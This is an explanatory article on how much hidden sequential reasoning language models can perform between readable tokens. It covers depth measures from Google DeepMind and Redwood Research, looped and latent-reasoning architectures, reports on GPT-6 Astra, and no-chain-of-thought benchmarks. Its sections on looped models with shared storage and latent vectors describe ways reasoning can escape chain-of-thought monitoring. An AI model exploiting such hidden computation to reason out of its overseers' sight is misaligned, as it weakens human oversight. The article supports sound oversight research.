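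The theorem uses circuits of AND and OR gates. For a given input, $d$ is the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1. A 1988 result shows that even estimating $d$ to within a constant factor is P-complete. Liu and colleagues turn this problem into a game.

1. The player sees a circuit with its input, next to a plain chain of $k$ gates that all output 1.
2. It picks a gate from one of them, and the other disappears.
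3. It may then pick one more gate per turn.
4. At the end, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked, or zero if any of its gates outputs 0.

A good player picks the circuit if $d$ is much larger than $k$ and the chain if $d$ is much smaller. Its first choices against chains of many different lengths therefore give an estimate of $d$, and all these games can run at the same time. A fast parallel player would thus give a fast parallel way to estimate $d$, which is impossible unless NC equals P. Under the same condition, no fast parallel player can always earn even 1% of the best possible reward. This differs from the blocks world, where the problem becomes easy if slightly wasteful plans are accepted.

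The game is artificial, though, and the theorem doesn't show that common tasks resemble it. Liu and colleagues say that a parallel method may cover most cases that occur in practice, or get close enough to the right answer. They also describe how a slow learning process can find a good policy once and compress it into a fast one, which gets around the theorem and matches the chess results. They call for more experiments to measure how sequential real tasks are.

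The experiments cited as evidence that planning needs many steps in sequence may have other explanations. In one, a network learning to control a simulated humanoid did better with eight narrow layers than with four layers 16 times as wide. The deeper network may have done better because depth helps networks learn, rather than because the task needs more sequential steps. In another, models solved more mathematics problems with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several short ones, for the same total number of tokens. But voting is a weak use of parallel computation, because each attempt starts from scratch instead of working on a different part of the problem.

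Liu and colleagues also argue that school word problems are probably inherently serial, because the quantities in them depend on one another like the gates of a circuit. But a typical word problem has a handful of steps, which may be too few for the number of layers to limit the model.

### When the environment supplies the steps

Agents rarely have to work out a whole plan before they act. The transformer in Fan and colleagues' grid task had to predict where 100 actions would lead. An agent that carried out those actions and saw its new square after each one would not need to keep track of its position. The environment would determine each new position, and the observation would enter the network at the first layer, as a written token does.

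Programming agents get a lot of sequential computation this way. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) takes up Liu and colleagues' hypothesis and gives improving code and fixing bugs as examples of strongly sequential work. But an agent that fixes a bug can run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. The program may run through billions of sequential steps that the model doesn't have to compute. With a good enough sense of what to try next, such an agent could reach a distant goal without forming a complete plan, in text or in its activations.

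Acting and observing the result works best when mistakes are easy to undo, because the environment shows only the consequences of actions the agent actually takes. In the blocks world, an agent can undo a wasted move with one more move. In Liu and colleagues' game, the first pick permanently removes the alternative, and in chess a wrong first move can lose the chance to force mate. An agent about to delete a folder of logs faces a similar risk, unless it can first try the deletion on a copy of the server. The amount of sequential computation the model itself must do therefore depends on how far ahead it has to look before it takes an action it can't undo.

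A written plan can also help an agent that doesn't need the extra sequential steps. Ruoss and colleagues' network could find several ways to win but kept switching between them, because nothing recorded which one it had started. A short note of which one it was following might have been enough to stop the switching.

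## How much sequential computation fits between two tokens

An agent that must plan far ahead can do only as much sequential computation without writing as one forward pass allows. The theorems don't give that amount for a real model, which has a fixed number of layers and a maximum text length. Researchers at Google DeepMind, and later at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have developed ways to quantify a real model's sequential depth.

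### Counting the longest hidden path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure sequential computation by circuit depth instead of the more obvious number of layers, because "layer" has no exact meaning. One attention operation contains several steps that depend on each other, and it isn't clear whether the small operations that rescale vectors between the larger ones should also count as layers. The wires of their circuits carry numbers of a fixed precision instead of single bits. A gate may add two numbers, multiply them, pick the larger one, or apply a function made of smooth pieces to one number.

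The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is the length of the longest path $P$ in the shallowest circuit $C$ that computes the same function:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{length}(P)$$

The number of gates in $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out circuits that list every possible input with its answer.

Opaque serial depth is the longest computation a system can do without passing through a readable step. Measuring it starts with marking the points in the computation that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the prompt and the generated tokens. Each marked point $u$ is a function $f^{u}_\theta$ of the marked points before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest $\mathrm{Depth}(f^{u}_\theta)$ over all marked points. For an ordinary language model, this is the depth of a single forward pass,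 the one over the longest text, no matter how many tokens the model writes.

Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical because it requires ruling out every shallower one. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network's own operations form such a circuit if each long sum is computed by adding numbers in pairs, which takes $\log_2 k$ levels for $k$ numbers.

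Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network. It takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
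| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9, but this is only an upper bound. The network's true depth is 1, because it computes a function of a single number whose graph is made of straight pieces, and the definition allows any such function as one gate. Large networks have no such simple shortcut, but nobody knows how far their true depth is below the count.

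### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this method to Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has depth 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole text of $T$ tokens, and the depth is $151 + 2\log_2 T$. Looking up the token's vector at the start adds 19 levels, a final rescaling adds 17, and scoring the vocabulary adds 12:

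$$19 + 22 \times 169 + 4\,(151 + 2\log_2 T) + 17 + 12 \;=\; 4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

The model can read at most 32,768 tokens, or $2^{15}$, which gives 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound for $T$ tokens | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

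The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters very little, since doubling it adds at most 20 levels. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, doubling the length adds none, because their circuits have majority gates.

Counting by hand takes hours, so the group also published a program that computes a bound from a network's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than the hand counts, because it misses some ways to reduce the number of levels. For example, it counts adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in a sum the network already computes.

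Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts and uses a few for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth, but the comparison is weak evidence because the mixture model had 28 layers instead of 48 and the count assumed a text of 512 tokens.

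### Redwood Research's count

Redwood Research's variant lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and replaces the polynomial limit on size with a fixed ceiling of $10^{26}$ gates. A polynomial limit is defined only for a family of ever larger networks, so it can't strictly limit the circuit for one model. The fixed ceiling is far above the size required for current models but still too low for a circuit that lists every possible input.

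The variant counts a token as readable if pretraining on human-understandable material gave the token its meaning, even if later training makes the model's text hard to follow. Developers can therefore work out the depth before they train a model. Summaries and notes that an agent writes for itself in ordinary text don't increase its depth. The programs it runs don't either, because Redwood Research doesn't count the computer running them as part of the AI system.

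This count gives 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. The table compares the two counts for one of the layers whose attention covers 512 tokens.

| Part of the layer | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 12 | 10 |
| Matching queries with keys | 9 | 9 |
| Marking positions, scaling and softmax | 14 | 3 |
| Adding up the weighted values | 10 | 10 |
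| Combining the heads' results | 12 | 10 |
| Feed-forward part | 28 | 25 |
| Rescaling vectors and adding results to the running total | 84 | 6 |
| Total | 169 | 73 |

Most of the difference comes from rescaling. To rescale a vector, the network must compute its length, which is a long sum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the next operation as waiting for that sum. But the next operation can start on the unscaled vector while the network computes the length, and a later gate can divide the result by the length. The network computes the same function either way, so the lower count is the better bound.

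For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives a rule of thumb:

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{length} \rceil + 17\big)$$

Width is the length of the vectors, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each layer contains three sums over the width and one over the inside of the feed-forward part, which is usually four times as wide and so takes two more levels. Matching a query with a key requires summing about 128 products, which takes seven levels, and attention also sums over the text. Everything else takes eight levels. These constants add up to $2 + 7 + 8 = 17$.

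A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the length of the text adds 60 levels and doubling the width adds 240, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

Among open models with a chain of thought, Redwood Research found none that exceeds 17,000 levels, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Some high figures are poor indicators of a model's ability to reason. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers twice runs a repetitive procedure that balances a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200, but the procedure has no learned weights and can't do any reasoning. Redwood considers this a flaw in its measure.

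The estimate also depends on what counts as one step. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so the rule of thumb gives it a depth of about 8,000. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher cited in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), estimated that GPT-3's forward pass takes about 400 sequential operations, or roughly four per layer. Both figures are reasonable, but a depth is informative only when compared with others counted the same way.

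Depth has grown slowly. Among open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If developers keep spending additional training compute equally on parameters and data, the number of parameters grows as the square root of compute, and depth grows as its eighth root. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by

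$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

or 22% a year, and would double every three to four years. Developers have added sequential computation much faster by training models to write more. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the first results to convince his team they could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023, the year of GPT-4's release.

### Whether a limit in the thousands excludes much

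Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that limits of this size mean much. In a comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he says he has asked experts in circuit complexity about such arguments, and they have so far agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The article takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already have hidden depths of more than 100 operations.

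The examples from complexity theory support him. Finding a route among 1,000 junctions took ten rounds of about ten levels each, so 100 levels are enough, and composing 1,000 shuffles takes ten rounds of merging. A prompt of 131,072 tokens contains about two million bits. For that input size, $\log_2 n$ is about 21 and $(\log_2 n)^2$ is about 441, so 5,160 levels are far more than a method with $(\log_2 n)^2$ levels needs. The circuit might still be too large to build, but depth wouldn't be the obstacle. A limit of 5,160 levels rules out 10,000 successive modular squarings with a 600-digit modulus, provided that no shortcut exists, but few everyday plans require a computation like that.

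The 5,160 levels allow far fewer than 5,160 steps of reasoning. In the model with 60 layers, most of the 86 levels in each layer add up long sums, and the network can't use them for anything else. If it follows a chain of lookups at one per layer, as in Chen and colleagues' construction, it can do about 60 lookups. The limit in layers is therefore much tighter than the limit in gates, though it is harder to define. We can't tell from either number whether a particular plan fits into one pass, because nobody knows how many levels or layers that plan requires.

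Bounds in the thousands are more useful for comparing designs. If the 60-layer model fed its final vector back into its first layer 1,000 times without producing text, its opaque serial depth would rise from 5,160 to more than five million. Redwood Research proposes its measure mainly to detect changes of this kind. Roger's threshold for a model that relies mainly on text is also generous, allowing up to 100,000 sequential operations between readable steps, or 250 passes through GPT-3 by his count. A standard transformer stays far below that, but a model that reasons for long without text would soon exceed it. Irving's objection still applies to smaller changes, because a model could go from 60 layers to 600 without crossing such a threshold.

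### Designs with more hidden depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived how opaque serial depth grows in several designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width, $T$ the number of tokens, $C$ the number of hidden reasoning steps and $k$ the number of times a looped model runs its layers. The entry for looped models follows from Redwood Research's rule that $k$ rounds multiply the depth by $k$. The last column applies each formula to the same example of 60 layers, width 8,192 and 131,072 tokens. It leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios between its values are meaningful.

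| Design | Depth grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,800 |
| Looped transformer | $kL(\log T + \log D)$ | 7,200 with four rounds |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ | 1.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought | $C L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1.8 million with 1,000 steps |

In a recurrent network, each layer passes a state from one token to the next. A hidden path can move up one layer or right one token, but never down. It therefore takes at most $L$ steps up and $T$ steps to the right, so the formula adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them.

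This formula applies only if the steps can't be combined. Mamba, a state-space model, has only slightly more depth than a transformer because its updates can be combined in pairs, even if the software runs it one token at a time. The updates in DeltaNets, which Moonshot's Kimi-K3 uses for part of its attention, can also be combined, but somewhat less efficiently. Redwood Research considers Kimi-K3's extra depth a moderate concern.

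In a latent chain of thought, information can also return to the first layer as a vector. COCONUT, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, feeds the final layer's vector into the first layer as the next input, in place of a token. Each reasoning step then adds the depth of a whole forward pass to the model's opaque serial depth. The formula counts these vectors as unreadable. If researchers learned to translate them reliably, the same network would have a much lower opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's measure treats new tokens that have no meaning in human language the same way as vectors, because it counts only tokens with a meaning from pretraining as readable.

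A model can also write ordinary words while it passes vectors back. Sebastian Raschka, a writer on model architectures, describes one such design, the full-bandwidth transformer, in his survey of looped designs. It combines each new token with the final vector from the previous position. In a test with a small base model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, as one would expect if some of the work had moved into the vectors. But the reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't test whether a conventional model with more layers would also write less.

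Some systems have no fixed limit. If a model can store activations in a permanent memory, read them back later and store new results computed from them, the hidden computation can continue from one conversation to the next. Diffusion models revise a whole draft several times, and their opaque serial depth depends on what carries over between revisions. If only the words carry over, the depth is that of a single pass. Google's DiffusionGemma also carries over vectors, so every revision adds to the depth.

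If a model with long latent reasoning still wrote out its plans, the cause would have to be something other than its architecture, such as habits from its training data.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. This makes it about as deep as a 44-layer model, but it stores the weights of only 22 layers. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. Looping saves no computation compared with an ordinary model of the same depth, since each token still goes through every round. Raschka notes that experiments suggest looping does not change how much information a model can store but improves its performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

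Up to this point, looping is just a cheaper way to store a deeper network. A model with 32 layers run twice isn't obviously harder to oversee than a model with 64 layers run once. The difference is that developers have to fix an ordinary network's depth before training, while some looped models can run more rounds later. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers at the start, four that repeat and two at the end. Its developers varied the number of rounds during training, and users can choose up to 64. With 64 rounds, each token goes through

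$$2 + 4 \times 64 + 2 = 260$$

layers. On a test of everyday common sense, Huginn stopped improving after about eight rounds, but it continued to gain from further rounds on mathematics and programming.

Other looped models use few rounds. Nanbeige's developers found that a third round brought little improvement for the extra computation and made training less stable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a literature summary by Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to which the largest looped model published by then had 20 billion parameters and used two rounds. The article's author had not read most of the papers behind that summary. Developers do have a reason to use a second round. Raschka reports a September 2026 study in which mixture-of-experts models that ran half their layers twice needed 7% to 18% less training compute than ordinary models to predict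 text equally well. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the leading models.

The number of rounds limits the hidden depth only if the model keeps the stored keys and values from different rounds apart. In Nanbeige, the second round at a later token can read results from both rounds at earlier tokens, but the first round can read only first-round results. Information therefore moves only from earlier layers to later ones, as in a standard transformer, and no path passes through more than 44 layers.

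Sharing storage between rounds saves memory but can remove this limit. Suppose a model runs its layers up to ten times per token but has storage for only five rounds. At the first token, the sixth round overwrites the first round's result. At the second token, the first round reads that sixth-round result, and the sixth round builds on it and overwrites it for the third token to read. Each token therefore adds about five rounds to the same chain. After 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 rounds long, although no token went through more than ten rounds and the tokens could be meaningless filler. Huginn's developers describe a storage scheme of this kind and note that it makes the computation deeper than the number of rounds. Nanbeige's developers found that their model performed worse when its two rounds shared storage, so they released the version with separate storage.

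### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

*The Information*, a technology news site, reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, with recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI released the model about two days later. Hashim notes that the report relied on a single anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

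Accounts differ on how much OpenAI conceded. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable, which implies some looping. Hashim writes only that Pachocki didn't deny using looping and that OpenAI referred further questions to his post. Raschka thinks looping very likely but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

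If Pachocki's statement covers the longest hidden path in a whole text, the first premise of the architecture explanation still holds for Astra. The model would have a fixed limit of at most twice GPT-4's depth, and any longer chain of steps would have to pass through tokens. If the statement covers only the computation for one token, a looped model with shared storage could satisfy it and still have hidden paths that lengthen with the text. His wording fits either reading, and OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra stores its keys and values.

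The comparison also doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the models just before it. Redwood Research thinks those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At 22% a year, depth would take between five and six years to triple. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a guess that Astra runs its layers three or four times. In posts quoted there, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks whether OpenAI could easily increase that number after training, perhaps with a little fine-tuning, and whether the design makes much greater depth attractive for future models. Pachocki's statement doesn't resolve either question, because it describes only the models as they were then.

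Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later, according to Kahn. He also said that reading models' chains of thought was becoming less reliable for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI published research on those reasons in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that models solve more without a chain of thought when they predict text better after pretraining, and that "some architectural changes" also increase what they can solve without one. OpenAI therefore describes architecture as one cause among several, but this doesn't confirm that Astra is looped. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still called Astra "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing the September press report.

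Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies work with outside evaluators to publish verified figures for the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models. A company could do this without revealing its designs, for instance by saying that a model has twice the depth of Gemma 3 27B, counted in the same way. A comparison with Gemma would be more informative than one with GPT-4, because outsiders can count Gemma's layers.

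## What trained models can do without writing anything

The number of layers limits how much sequential computation a model can do in one forward pass. To find out how much it actually does, researchers compare its score when it must answer immediately with its score when it can write first. A lower score without writing may mean that the model has too few layers or, as with multiplication, that it didn't learn to use them in training.

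### Small transformers

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on small transformers they trained from scratch. Three of their tasks were shuffles of five objects, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. The fourth, adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, is easy to do in parallel.

Chains of thought in the training data give a model more to learn from, because they contain every intermediate result as well as the answer. Li and colleagues therefore added a condition they call "hint", in which the model learns to output the intermediate results at the input positions but never reads them back. During training, this model gets information similar to what a model with a chain of thought gets, but it has no extra sequential steps.

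Shallow transformers given hints learned to add lists of moderate length, but they did not learn the shuffles. Accuracy on shuffles mostly stayed near 20% without a chain of thought, the same as guessing among five possible answers. Transformers that used a chain of thought learned the shuffles well, and they needed only one layer for repeated squaring. On all three hard tasks, transformers did better with a chain of thought than with hints, and the difference was largest when they had few layers.

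These results fit the theory, but a lack of depth doesn't explain all the failures. In the squaring task, the modulus was a prime $p$ below 1,000. Only the exponent's remainder after division by $p-1$ then affects the answer, so anyone who knows the modulus can use the shortcut that worked for 77. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task doesn't quite meet the conditions of the usual hardness assumption. Transformers without a chain of thought still had difficulty learning it.

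### Word problems and knowledge questions

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, August 2026) made the same comparison with three ready-made open models on five standard benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH contains harder competition problems. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science, respectively. HumanEval contains tasks that require writing short Python functions.

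In one condition, the model was prompted to answer directly, with its output limited to 32 tokens on most of the tests. In the other, it could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without and then with a chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen-2.5-32B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23 → 91 | 14 → 74 | 40 → 94 |
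| MATH | 17 → 84 | 5 → 63 | 32 → 87 |
| MMLU | 74 → 79 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 91 → 91 | 82 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| HumanEval | 74 → 46 | 52 → 61 | 62 → 85 |

Writing raised the mathematics scores by 54 to 68 points and the knowledge and science scores by less than 5. Sprague and colleagues' 2025 review of more than 100 papers, which Kurtulush cites, found a similar pattern. On MMLU, 95% of the benefit came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

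Kurtulush attributes the difference to serial depth, placing the mathematics tests among P-complete problems and the knowledge tests in TC0. These labels don't quite fit, because complexity classes describe how the computation a problem requires grows with the length of its input, and the word problems are capped at eight steps. When another language model classified the questions one by one, its labels agreed poorly with his, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and he had set a target of 0.7. He also concedes that the models may have done well on the knowledge tests partly because they had seen the questions in training.

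Comparing questions within each benchmark gives better evidence. When models answered without a chain of thought, their accuracy fell steadily as the number of dependent steps rose, but it hardly changed when they wrote one. The architecture explanation predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if each hidden step had a fixed chance of going wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve 81% of two-step problems and 43% of eight-step problems, even if it had more than enough layers for all the steps.

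The number of layers also predicts the scores poorly. The Qwen model with 28 layers beat the Llama model with 32 on both mathematics tests when neither could write out its steps. Eight steps of school arithmetic should fit into 28 layers if each step takes at most three. These models probably failed because they had not learned to do the steps reliably in one pass.

The programming results don't help settle this. A Python function can't fit into 32 tokens, so Kurtulush allowed 256 even in the direct condition, which gave the model many forward passes. Without a chain of thought, the smaller Qwen model also did better than the larger one, which suggests that something other than depth affected the scores.

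### Measuring hidden reasoning in human time

Researchers often report a no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon for leading models. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated it from easy mathematics problems. Greenblatt got the human times by asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students.

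Rohan Subramani, who has tested models on his own questions, says that earlier models had no-CoT time horizons of two to three minutes and that horizons had been doubling about once a year. GPT-6 Astra was far above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the model's results on 37 benchmarks. The prompt told the model to give its final answer immediately and stop, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning.

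To estimate a horizon, the researchers fitted a curve that has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, after a correction for lucky guesses. The horizon is $h$, and $s$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Astra's horizon was difficult to estimate because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Fitting the curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 150 minutes, largely because few of the tasks were long enough for Astra to fail. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. The horizon dropped to 18.7 minutes, with $s$ about 0.55. When they instead left out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered, the horizon was 9.2 minutes.

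They settled on a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider one of 8 minutes to an hour. They also cite an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. In December, the institute's report on its pre-release tests of new models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected. It reports, for example, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

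With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half, so its 19-minute horizon does not mean that it can do anything a person can do in 19 minutes. The curve that gives these figures also gives Astra a 26% chance on a two-hour task. It describes long tasks badly, because the imaginary data were based on the assumption that Astra has no chance on a task of that length.

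The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of task. These are some of the separate estimates for Astra.

| Task | Correct answers | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 55% | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
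| Tower of London | 70% | 17 seconds | 14 to 23 seconds |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 15% | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |

In the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning, a person works out how to move coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. This puzzle and chess puzzles come closest to planning in the sense used here, and Astra's horizon on them is much shorter than on mathematics. The gap may have other causes, such as difficulty in reading a board or a set of pegs from text. Even so, the half-hour figure for mathematics is poor evidence that Astra could, without writing anything, form a plan that takes a person half an hour.

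How long a problem takes a person is only a rough guide to its serial depth. A person adds 200 numbers one at a time, while a shallow circuit can add them in parallel. Some problems that take a contestant 20 minutes may need few sequential steps from a model that has already learned the right method.

### Chains of facts

Multi-hop questions measure sequential steps more directly, because a model needs the answer to one part before it can look up the next. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model that answers in two steps first identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalls his mother.

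Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately. For the first, they checked whether an indirect mention of Stevie Wonder strengthened the representation of him in the model's activations. For the second, they checked whether a stronger representation led the model to make better use of its stored information about his mother. They found both hops in more than 80% of prompts for some kinds of question. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first hop and only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

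The order of a network's steps could explain this. Suppose a model stores who people's mothers are in layer 20 but identifies the singer only by layer 30. That is too late for the lookup, because the model can get the name back to layer 20 only by writing it out. Adding layers at the top would help only if training also stored a second copy of the fact higher up.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The correct answer is the United States, and a model could give it just because her name often appears near that country's in training text. The paper argues that a fair test must exclude such questions, and it scores a model only on questions where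 the model knows each separate fact.

Subramani wrote 24 prompts to test Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. He ran each at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model, and allowed no reasoning tokens. The shortest prompt in one series asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The model has to recall the inventor, count the letters and recall the element. Each longer prompt replaces a name with a description that the model must resolve first.

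| What the question gives in place of Belgrade | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade itself | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The last step is the easiest to look up, since Einstein's birthplace is well known, yet adding it cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. This suggests that the chain's length itself caused part of the difficulty. But the 20% figure comes from only 20 answers, and all four versions end with the same three steps. Asking a model the same question 50 times shows how reliably it answers that question, but not how well it would answer others of the same length.

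Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. He thinks Astra may have skipped a step in some questions, but probably not in most. Astra often fails questions that he estimates people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes, yet it solves competition problems that take people much longer.

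Success depends on more than the number of steps. On a separate task of chained lookups, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found perfect accuracy up to ten lookups in a row. But both models failed every time on a cipher that requires few sequential steps once the rule is known, since a network could decode all the letters at once. Each pair of letters in the code stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "oy" stands for "t". The hard part was probably finding the rule from a single example.

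### Random arithmetic

The benchmark LatentMathBench, which its creator built after seeing Subramani's results, tests models on randomly generated programs, so a model doesn't need rare facts and can't have seen the answers in training. One program starts with $a=8$, $b=9$, $c=2$ and $d=3$ and then has 20 lines such as $b = b - d$ and $d = a + 1$. An unfinished remark such as "b is now ..." follows each line and gives the model extra positions at which to work out the new value. The model is allowed to write only the final number.

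Astra could handle programs about four times as long as Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to 50%.

The creator then noticed a flaw. Astra could predict the result of some long programs with a single variable without carrying out all the steps. This is possible because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. For example, dividing a whole number by a larger one and dropping the remainder always gives zero, so the steps that produced the smaller number no longer affect the result.

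Two new versions remove this shortcut. One only swaps values, and the other uses only addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. These operations can produce any value, so a model can't guess the result by picking a common value. All the models scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still got about three times as far as the others.

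Following the swaps still doesn't require one sequential step per line. Swaps are a simple kind of shuffle, so a network could follow a long list in a few rounds by merging neighbouring ones in pairs. No published result shows whether Astra does this.

### Depth that earlier models left unused

Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had already used all its layers on the random programs, and Astra spent as many layers on each line as GPT-4 did, Astra could have got at most twice as far. On the first version, it got seven times as far.

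Training could close this gap without adding layers. A 100-layer network that spends 20 layers on each step can do five steps in one pass. If better training cuts this to four layers per step, the same network can do 25. A network can also learn to merge steps and do more of the work in parallel. GPT-4 therefore had enough layers for longer calculations than it could do. The exception would be if Astra shares storage between loops in a way that lets hidden chains grow with the text, which Pachocki's figure might not cover.

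This weakens the fourth premise of the architecture explanation, that the limit on sequential computation constrains real models in practice. Models fail at many problems when they can't write out intermediate steps, but GPT-4 seems to have failed at problems well within the limit set by its number of layers. A better-trained network of the same depth could have computed in one pass some of what GPT-4 needed to write down.

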